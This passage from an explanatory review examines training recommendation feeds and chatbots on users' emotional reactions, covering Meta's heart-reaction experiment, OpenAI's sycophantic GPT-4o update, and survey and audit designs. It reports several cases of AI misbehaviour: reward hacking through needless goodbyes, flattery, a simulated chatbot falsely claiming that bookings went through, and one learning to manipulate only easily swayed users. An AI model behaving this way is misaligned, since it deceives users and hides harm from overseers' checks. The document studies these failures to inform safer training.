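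This is better evidence about emotion than word counts, because people reported their own feelings soon after seeing the posts. It is consistent with the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which the platform's ranking made readers angrier. Neither experiment trained a ranking on reactions, but both show that the choice of posts can change how people feel in the moment.

Lasting changes are harder to find. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested a chronological feed, a feed with no reshared posts and a feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources. None had a detectable effect on political polarisation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test since then, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024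 election. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from credible sources.

Taken together, the new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by only 0.03 standard deviations. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was about 20 seconds a day or less. Their wellbeing didn't change, and they reported somewhat more negative experiences on the platforms.

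That last result complicates training a feed on users' reports. These feeds contained posts chosen for their benefits to society, but users seem to have liked the feeds a little less, so a system that learned from immediate satisfaction might have rejected them.

The small effects don't prove that ranking matters little. The browser extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. The researchers also expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking, because people would adapt their posts to it.

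### What platforms disclose now

Outsiders can't easily tell how much reactions count today. Facebook said in 2021 that the Angry reaction still carried no weight in ranking. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, lists many of the signals used to rank the feed, including how many friends liked a post and how long a user usually spends on posts. One of the system's models predicts whether a user will open the list of people who reacted. But Meta doesn't give the signals' weights or say whether a Love counts differently from an Angry. Users can state their preferences more clearly by pressing "Show more" or "Show less", which temporarily raises or lowers the scores of similar posts.

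X users can like a post with a heart but can't react with an angry face. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an unofficial and possibly outdated guide to X's ranking, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 10 to 75 for replies and other responses that take more effort. With weights like these, an angry reply would raise a post's ranking far more than a like.

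## What happened when chatbots were trained on user reactions?

A chatbot trained on reactions can change what it writes, whereas Facebook could only rank posts that people had already written. Han and colleagues trained Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, to earn more hearts and then tested it on real users. They counted hearts and didn't measure wellbeing, but their paper describes each step from a user's tap to a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

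### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI users give a heart by pressing and holding a reply, then picking the Love reaction. The team compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wanted a signal common enough to learn from, easy to interpret as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, though they say the choice of signal often begins with "vibes".

The researchers measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning that a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after first trying the chatbot. When the share of replies that a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the user sent. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

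Suppose new users each get ten replies on their first day, and some give a single heart while others give none. If 50% of those who give none come back, 8% higher odds means that about 52% of those who give one do. The replies may not be the reason for the difference, because people who already like chatbots could both give more hearts and return more often. Retention also isn't the same as wellbeing, since some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew attached to a chatbot they liked less and less.

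### A model that predicts hearts

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% of their million training examples to give the reward model enough hearts to learn from. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 or 0 for whether the reply got a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

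Most reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same message, which makes it easier to identify what made one reply better. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a heart may depend more on the user's message than on the reply. To test how much this matters, the team took a public dataset of annotators' preferences, discarded one reply from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 3%. This supports training on unpaired replies, but it is weaker evidence for training on hearts, because annotators had judged every pair in that dataset, while almost all of Meta's replies get no reaction.

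The finished model favoured empathetic, emotional language and farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering these cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward instead.

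### What the correlation of 0.95 means

The team then checked the reward model against ten candidate versions of the chatbot, none directly trained to earn hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Meta had also tried each version on live users and counted the hearts they gave. Across the ten versions, the average score correlated with the change in the rate of hearts at 0.95.

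This is good evidence that Meta could tell before a release whether a new version would earn more hearts. But with only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even that assumes the versions were independent. The model can also be wrong about many single replies and still rank the versions correctly, because its errors average out over 10,000 prompts.

The correlation is between predicted and counted hearts, so it doesn't show that hearts measure satisfaction, let alone wellbeing. It could be just as high if people gave hearts purely out of politeness. It also comes from versions that hadn't been trained on the score, so it couldn't show what would happen once a chatbot was trained to raise it.

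### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot from the same Llama 3 model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), which were based on annotators' judgements. The versions differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and the engineers used the highest-scoring one to update it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

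| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 at a weight of 0.1 and 1,280 at a weight of 0.3. The 95% intervals for these increases are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The increase at 0.1 could therefore be due to chance, but the increase at 0.3 is very unlikely to be.

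The reward model's score rose by 18% and 33%, both within those intervals, so the model still predicted hearts reasonably well after the chatbot had trained on it.

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages indicate the direction of the change better than its size. A reward model's score has no natural zero, so a fall from 1.53 to 1.28 doesn't mean that the chatbot became 16% less useful. The chatbot also started saying goodbye for no reason, which makes it harder to dismiss the lower score on the grounds that it reflects annotators' priorities, which hearts were meant to replace with users' own.

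### Why the chatbot began saying goodbye

People often give a heart to end a conversation warmly. In Meta's training data, a reply that included "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as an average reply. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. In one of the team's examples, a user greets the chatbot, which answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

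This is reward hacking (raising a score in ways that don't serve its purpose) and an example of causal Goodhart. The team probably made it easier by giving each reward its own set of prompts. On the prompts meant for earning hearts, no helpfulness score penalized a needless goodbye.

But the goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. Hearts rose by 28%. If replies with "bye" had stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

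In another of the team's examples, a user says their day is going badly. Both versions of the chatbot offer to listen. The ordinary version ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the version trained on hearts ends by saying that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. The reward model scored the second reply higher. Some people would find it kinder, but it doesn't ask what happened, and someone who wanted to talk might stop there.

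Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the ordinary version did. That isn't necessarily bad, because a chatbot that always ends with "How can I help you further?" may keep people talking after they have got what they came for. But hearts reward a warm ending whether or not the user was ready to stop.

### Other signals at Meta

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's social chatbots, ran into related problems. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs ratings, written feedback and further messages, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering and made annotators' preferences the main reward. They used only two of the user signals, thumbs-up and further messages, to help pick replies for the chatbot to imitate. They describe using such signals directly in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

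Training the chatbot on hearts encourages it to close the conversation, while training it on further messages from the user encourages it to keep the conversation going.

Relying on annotators didn't prevent over-optimisation. The team's reward model usually scored a new version's replies higher than the old version's in 50% to 65% of comparisons. For the twelfth version, the figure reached 70.7% on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% on prompts from inside the company. When Meta released that version in a live test, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated anything above 65% as a warning. The goal throughout was engagement, and seven of the eight versions they released did better on it than the one before. The paper gives no evidence on whether users were better off.

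*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on the Love-reaction method, but its model predicts several user behaviours over different lengths of time. Engineers can then see which behaviour a chatbot is exploiting and reward or penalise that one separately. With the goodbyes, for example, they might notice that users were giving more hearts while conversations were getting shorter, but they would still have to decide whether shorter conversations were worse.

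### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI had a much more public failure with GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

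The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and brought in fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users can favour agreeable answers, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

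This account doesn't show that the thumbs ratings caused the problem by themselves. OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed, and outsiders can't work it out because users got all the changes at once. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, also says that the company already used thumbs ratings to shape the model's behaviour. Plausibly, the signal was harmless at a low weight and did damage once it counted for more relative to the others. The Meta experiment fits this, because the repetitive goodbyes appeared at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

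*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how optimising learned preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. One way to optimise harder is to generate more drafts and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. In an extreme case, one draft in five is sycophantic and the reward model always scores sycophantic drafts above the others. A chatbot that writes a single draft then flatters the user 20% of the time. Keeping the best of four drafts raises this to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), and keeping the best of sixteen raises it to 97%. A real reward model would have a weaker bias towards sycophancy, but the effect of a weak bias also grows with the number of drafts.

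OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

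The user test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the company had also added to the training. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after finishing the release. User feedback had helped alert it to the problem over the weekend. The company doesn't say what kind of feedback this was, but written complaints can show a company that its chatbot has become a flatterer in a way that counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't.

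OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user tests look good. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better signal, since people can tire of flattery, but a user who has come to depend on the chatbot may also be very satisfied with it.

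### Learning which users are easily swayed

Meta and OpenAI both judged their chatbots mainly by averages, which can hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on thumbs ratings could produce such harm. They trained a small Llama 3 chatbot on ratings from language models that played the users. The conversations included personal problems, requests for advice, political questions and travel bookings.

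In the booking conversations, the chatbot's attempt to book failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In the other settings, it learned to tell people what they wanted to hear, even when this encouraged something harmful.

The researchers then changed the personal conversations so that most users gave good ratings to good advice and only 2% still rewarded the chatbot for telling them what they wanted to hear. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from the information it had about them and behaved badly only with them. Training rewarded this because, out of 100 users, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice can get at most 98 thumbs-up, while one that gives bad advice to the two who prefer it can get all 100.

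Someone checking the chatbot's average behaviour would have seen little wrong. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the bad behaviour but didn't eliminate it. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking conversations stopped making false claims about the booking and began discouraging users from travelling, which the second model was less likely to catch.

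No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment can show how training on such ratings affects a chatbot, but not how often people give them. They accept that the simulated ratings aren't representative, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. But they argue that the ratings only have to be realistic for a small minority of users, since 2% was enough.

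That reply is fairly strong. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found that users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, so some real ratings do reward harm. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which ordinary training on human feedback led a model to mislead real annotators about whether its answers were correct.

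A commercial chatbot might not single people out in the same way. Each simulated user came with a character description, which in the main experiment implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted without that hint, but the two groups still had to differ in some way that the chatbot could detect. Real ratings are also rare and erratic, unlike the consistent simulated ones, so a pattern that holds for one user in fifty would be harder to learn from them. But a large company has far more ratings to learn from, and a chatbot that remembers its users has more information about them than a short description provides.

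### Rewards from expressed emotion

A system can get an emotional reward from what users type as well as from buttons. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried this several years before ChatGPT, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 simple chatbots online and collected about 14,000 exchanges with people. They then trained new chatbots on different rewards taken from the same conversations, such as how positive the user's next message was, how long the conversation lasted, and how many times the user typed "ha".

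Ninety paid participants talked to the new chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including quality and empathy. The chatbot trained on positive sentiment got the highest total, 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes got 13.0, because people seldom voted even though the researchers had asked them to. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain, but the result supported the idea that users' messages may be a more plentiful signal than their clicks.

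Chatbots trained only to maximise the reward asked a question every turn and made every message as long as possible, in sentences that barely made sense. A penalty for moving away from normal language fixed that, and the chatbots became polite, supportive and cheerful. Users answered more positively, but they didn't rate the conversations any higher in quality than those with the original chatbot, which had no such training. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards were an imperfect proxy for quality.

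Users may also reply cheerfully to a chatbot's cheerful messages out of politeness. When one of these chatbots apologised for no reason, the user told it not to be sorry and said it had done a good job. A program that scores sentiment would count that reply as a success, even though the user was comforting the chatbot.

### Rewards from simulated emotion

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, replaced the human user with a language model. It plays a person with a character, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, the language model writes down this person's inner thoughts and updates their emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

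The method solves several problems with heart reactions. Every reply gets a score, so there are no missing reactions to interpret. No real user has to talk to a half-trained chatbot. The reward also depends on the whole conversation, so a kind sentence that doesn't help the rest of the conversation shouldn't raise it much.

A small open model trained this way improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support, close to the best commercial models of mid-2025. Its scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed. But no real person judged the results. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, played by the same language model, DeepSeek-V3. With a simulated user who was more reserved and harder to please, the model scored 59.6, so most of the improvement remained when the user's personality changed.

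Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulated user derives it through explicit steps that anyone can inspect. This makes the score easy to audit, but it could still be wrong. A heart tapped by a person may or may not match what that person feels, but a simulated user's score is a number produced by another program, so it has to be judged by whether a real person in the same situation would feel the same way. The researchers say that the scores correlate strongly with established psychological questionnaires and with ratings of empathy. This is useful evidence of validity, but it comes from evaluating chatbots, and the correlation might not hold for a chatbot trained on the score.

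During training, praise and deeper expressions of empathy became much more common in the chatbots' replies, while advice and analysis of the person's problem stayed rare. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They may be right for someone who mostly needs to be heard. But for someone with an unpaid bill or an untreated illness, more praise and little advice looks a lot like what flattery would produce. This is a reason to check whether the chatbots learned empathy or flattery, since the score at the end of a ten-turn conversation can't be used to distinguish them.

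The models that learned to write out their reasoning before each reply improved most in empathy and in understanding what the person needed. Models without this step were more likely to use stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". Stock phrases are an easy way to raise this reward, roughly as "bye" was for Meta's, so it is encouraging that a change in the training made them less common.

### How far can a chatbot change its users?

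How worrying it is that a chatbot might earn reactions by changing its users' tastes depends on how much influence chatbots really have.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in open argument across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

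But the people in those conversations knew that someone was trying to persuade them and kept listening. A chatbot that gradually shifts its users' views during everyday use would have to work differently. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that kind of chatbot by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

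Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The researchers think experiments that assign people to an open argument probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through one.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can reshape its users' opinions unnoticed during ordinary use. It also makes the drifting interests in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues look less realistic, at least for political views. It is weaker evidence about emotional habits, because a policy comes up only occasionally, while a chatbot's warmth or flattery is present in every reply. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, three or four weeks were enough to affect people's attachment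 to a chatbot or their satisfaction with their friends.

The chatbot in this experiment also followed instructions from the researchers and, unlike the one in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, hadn't learned from users' reactions which arguments worked on whom. As in Facebook's wellbeing survey, the small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people.

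## Which ways of collecting and using emotional reports hold up better?

Meta's heart reactions had several weaknesses. Users chose whether to react, they usually reacted on the spot, and the training rewarded the chatbot for every extra heart. A company can change each of these separately by deciding whom to ask, when to ask, what to ask and how much the answers influence training.

### Asking a random sample

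Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at a 2023 workshop were using item-level surveys, which also reach people who would have scrolled past without reacting. But some people ignore the question, and most posts never get an answer. Platforms therefore train a model to predict what each user would say about each post, and use the predictions to help rank posts.

One platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation in answers. That is far too weak to establish what one person thinks of one post, but it is more useful for choosing among many posts. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better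 on some topics than others, so a feed could improve for people who watch cat videos but not for people who follow politics.

Facebook's tests suggest that even weak predictions help. In 2020, the company added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. A 2022 analysis covers a model that predicted dislikes, partly from people pressing the X that hides a post. Using the model raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. Answers to two other questions, about whether posts led to useful political discussion or helped people understand political issues, rose by about 4%. This test is good evidence because Facebook checked the model against survey questions it hadn't learned to predict.

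*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A model trained on the answers now gives some videos a modest boost and demotes others. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But the ratings were answers to the same question Meta had trained on, so they show only that the company can improve its own survey score. The question is also about interests rather than wellbeing, so someone with an eating disorder could truthfully say that a diet video matches theirs.

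YouTube instead asks viewers to rate the video. According to its description of its recommendation system, viewers give videos one to five stars, and only videos with four or five count towards "valued watchtime". Viewers also say why they gave a high or low rating, for example because the video was inspirational. YouTube's help pages still list satisfaction surveys among the signals. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a report on an interview from September 2026, Todd Beaupré of YouTube says that the weight on each signal varies by person, moment and device. He gave no data on how well the surveys work. He also said YouTube judges long-term value partly by whether people come back, which is a measure of retention.

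A survey can also end up measuring retention, depending on the question the company chooses. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compares three questions that Meta put to random viewers in 18 countries, with more than 58,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question raised the accuracy of predictions of who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers to the other two made no significant difference.

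A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts retention would therefore drop "Was this video worth your time?", which comes closest to asking whether the video benefited the viewer. Someone who can't stop opening an app they dislike could truthfully answer that they're very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their next-day predictions and 14-day experiment don't establish longer-term value to users.

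### Asking later and in private

People asked about a video or a reply right after it are still amused or relieved. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms wait until the user next opens the app, then ask about the last session. People may judge an evening of random videos differently the next day. But someone who regretted the evening enough to delete the app would never get the question, so a platform that wants accurate results has to contact people who have left, for example by email.

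Longer delays let more of the consequences show but make it harder to tell which reply caused them. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are much more difficult to model than hearts. A company can avoid this problem by evaluating whole versions of a chatbot. If it randomly assigns users to two versions and asks about their lives a month later, it doesn't need to know which of several hundred replies helped. But a month of use then yields one comparison instead of millions of labels, so delayed reports are much better suited to testing a system than to training it.

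Delay also doesn't help with harm that people never recognise, as with the Claude users who still believed in a conspiracy against them.

Private random surveys hide people's answers from their friends and are harder to manipulate than public buttons. Cunningham and colleagues describe people reporting or blocking posts to change what others see. A group can't do this with a survey if its members don't know who will be asked. But the company still sees the answers, so users who think that a low score will change how their chatbot responds to them, or that an advertiser might learn of it, may still answer guardedly.

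### Asking about specific experiences

Broad wellbeing scores hardly change when a feed changes. Answers to narrower questions change more readily, which one platform at the workshop summed up as "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but raising their general wellbeing is quite difficult.

The feed experiment by Stray and colleagues measured both general wellbeing and people's experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks. Across all the alternative feeds, an index of four questions about those experiences worsened by 0.038 SD, while there was no effect on general wellbeing. The index also helped to identify which feeds were a problem. It fell by 0.068 SD with the feed that added news and by 0.064 SD with the one that challenged political stereotypes, but did not fall significantly with the one that promoted constructive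 posts and demoted insults.

Instagram built a more detailed version in 2021. It became public when an internal presentation (Instagram, 2024) appeared as a court exhibit. The company asked random users about five issues from a list of 22, such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances and feeling worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Users said whether each had happened in the last seven days. Those who said yes could also be asked which emotions they had felt and how long the feelings had lasted. These answers are more informative than an angry-face reaction because they connect a feeling to its cause and show whether it lasted.

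Instagram asked many of the questions to both ordinary users and a group it had held back from recent changes, and it surveyed enough people to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported fewer disturbing images and less difficulty posting than the held-back group, but more concern about how Instagram might use their data. Instagram could have missed these opposite results if it had used a single satisfaction score.

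Asking users also reveals problems that counting rule violations misses. Twitter once said that more than 99% of the content people saw there was healthy. In a survey by the University of Southern California's Neely Center, 23% of Twitter users said that within four weeks they had seen posts that could increase hate, fear or anger between groups. psychoftech, in *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, attributes the gap mainly to the fact that most posts users consider harmful break no rules. Twitter's figure is also a share of content, while the survey's is a share of users. If 1% of posts are harmful, a person who sees 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful post.

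Specific questions about chatbots have a serious gap, because users can't report a bad experience they don't recognise as bad. People in the sycophancy experiments liked being flattered, so asking them about a list of unwanted experiences wouldn't have detected the flattery.

### Four ways to use a report

How a company uses emotional reports matters as much as how it collects them. It can make them the whole training objective, count them as one term among several, use them as a constraint or veto, or keep them out of training and use them only for audits.

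Suppose a user asks for help with a difficult email and the chatbot drafts three replies, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts |
|---|---|---|
| A plain draft of the email | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A draft with a kind sentence | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sympathy and a goodbye, with no draft | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If hearts are the objective, the goodbye wins. If they are one term among several, the outcome depends on the weight *w*:

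score = helpfulness + *w* × predicted hearts

The plain draft wins when *w* is below 0.33, the kind draft when *w* is between 0.33 and 1.25, and the goodbye when *w* is above 1.25. A moderate weight gives the best result here, but engineers don't know the safe range in advance, and that range can shrink when the chatbot learns a new way to earn hearts. Han and colleagues looked for a good weight by trying several and reading the replies.

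They also propose, but haven't tested, a stricter rule that rewards predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. With a minimum helpfulness of 0.7, the goodbye in the example would get no credit for its hearts and would lose however heavily hearts were weighted. They expect the chatbot could still say goodbye when a user is ready to leave, but would gain nothing from doing so every turn. The rule would probably stop the crude goodbyes, but a helpful reply that flatters would still beat an equally helpful one that doesn't. The helpfulness score is also a model's prediction, so the chatbot might learn to score just above the minimum without being helpful.

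A company can use emotional reports as a constraint. For example, it could train its chatbot for helpfulness and reject any version that makes users report more distress. Training then doesn't reward the chatbot for pushing the reports beyond the required level. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts in a similar way, by blocking the release of any version that would earn fewer. They add that the company should also check helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts mostly capture a positive tone.

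A veto works less well the more often engineers try to get past it. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the team tries 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

It also matters whether a company will act on users' reports when doing so reduces visits. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers and demoted posts it predicted people would call bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that this reduced objectionable content but also led people to open Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed and didn't reduce visits. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. In this case, though, users' reports were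 one term in the ranking, while a drop in visits was almost enough to block a change based on them.

YouTube sometimes overrules its users' reports of satisfaction. For example, it demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, while acknowledging that a person may be very satisfied with them. This limits the spread of bad information that users like, but someone other than the user has to decide which information is bad.

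The last use is to keep a report out of training and use it only to judge the results. Training then can't teach the system to exploit the question's weaknesses directly. YouTube holds back some survey answers from training, but only to check whether its model predicts the star ratings correctly. Those answers can't show whether well-chosen videos leave people better off, because the system is designed to raise the same ratings.

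An audit is only worth doing if a bad result has consequences, but those consequences give engineers some reason to optimise for the measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between measures in a ranking formula, measures used to decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two, and measures that teams use as goals over 6 to 12 months. If engineers check a wellbeing survey before every launch and keep whatever scores best, they're slowly optimising for it by hand. Auditors can limit this by testing rarely, changing some of the questions and not telling the engineers which questions will be used.

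### Testing whether the signal survives

Meta randomly assigned users to chatbots with different weights on hearts, so it already had the first half of a good test. What it lacked was a wellbeing survey. A full test would go like this:

1. Randomly assign people, rather than single conversations, to a chatbot trained on reactions or to the same chatbot without that training.
2. Let them use it for several weeks at least. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.
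3. Draw a random sample from everyone assigned at the start, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and ask them privately about recent feelings, life satisfaction and purpose. Training must never use these answers.
4. Compare average wellbeing between the groups, then check whether reactions predict wellbeing equally well in both.

Both comparisons in the last step are necessary. Suppose that in the untrained group, each extra heart a person gives per month is associated with 0.05 SD higher wellbeing, and that the trained chatbot receives one more heart per person per month. If extra hearts reflect real benefit, the trained group should score 0.05 SD higher. If it scores no higher, either training has broken the link between hearts and wellbeing, or the link was never causal and existed only because cheerful people give more hearts and also report better lives. The first explanation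 is more likely if the correlation is much weaker in the trained group, and the second if it is the same in both groups.

The test needs many participants because the likely effects are small. The table uses the same rule of thumb for sample size as before, but with the more exact 15.7 instead of 16. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The last column uses the response rate from Stray and colleagues' study, in which 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension (22%) answered the final survey.

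| Effect to detect | Answers needed per group | People to enrol per group if 22% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 7,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 29,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 718,000 |

Measuring wellbeing at the start of the test as well as at the end reduces the number of answers needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts that number by about half, to 3,200 answers per group for an effect of 0.05 SD.

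Comparing the correlations can take just as many people. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.10 in one group from 0.05 in the other takes about 6,200 answers per group, while detecting a drop from 0.22 to zero takes just over 300.

A test of this size could still miss harm to a minority of users. If 5% of users were very lonely at the start, a group of 6,300 would contain about 315 of them, enough to detect an effect of 0.22 standard deviations but not a smaller one. Researchers should therefore choose the vulnerable groups in advance and recruit extra people from them.

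Dropouts are a bigger threat than a small sample because collecting more data doesn't remove the bias they cause. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but in one group, 5% of the people who would have answered leave before the survey, and they would have scored 1 SD below average. The average of those who remain rises by about 0.05 SD, which is as large as the effect the test was designed to detect. Researchers should report how many people answered in each group, follow up with a random sample of those who didn't, and show how low the missing scores would have to be to reverse the result. They also need to check that people haven't started using the scale differently, for example by having them rate the vignettes about fictional people.

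### Privacy, consent and who runs the test

Checking whether reactions predict wellbeing requires linking each person's reactions to their survey answers, which creates a record of who is lonely or anxious. Companies already hold similar records. Instagram planned to combine its 2021 survey answers with each user's country, gender, number of followers and time spent on the app, and some of the respondents were 13 to 15 years old. An auditor could run the main test with only a random code for each person, the group they were in, how many reactions they gave and their survey answers. The conversations could stay with the company, and the auditor could delete the codes after the analysis.

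The participants in the study by Stray and colleagues had all agreed to take part, unlike the users in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. Requiring consent can bias the results, because volunteers may differ from other users, and those who know a chatbot's purpose may answer accordingly. Researchers can reduce the second problem by telling people that they may get one of several versions without saying which. They should also set a level of harm at which they will stop the test, since one version may be bad for its users.

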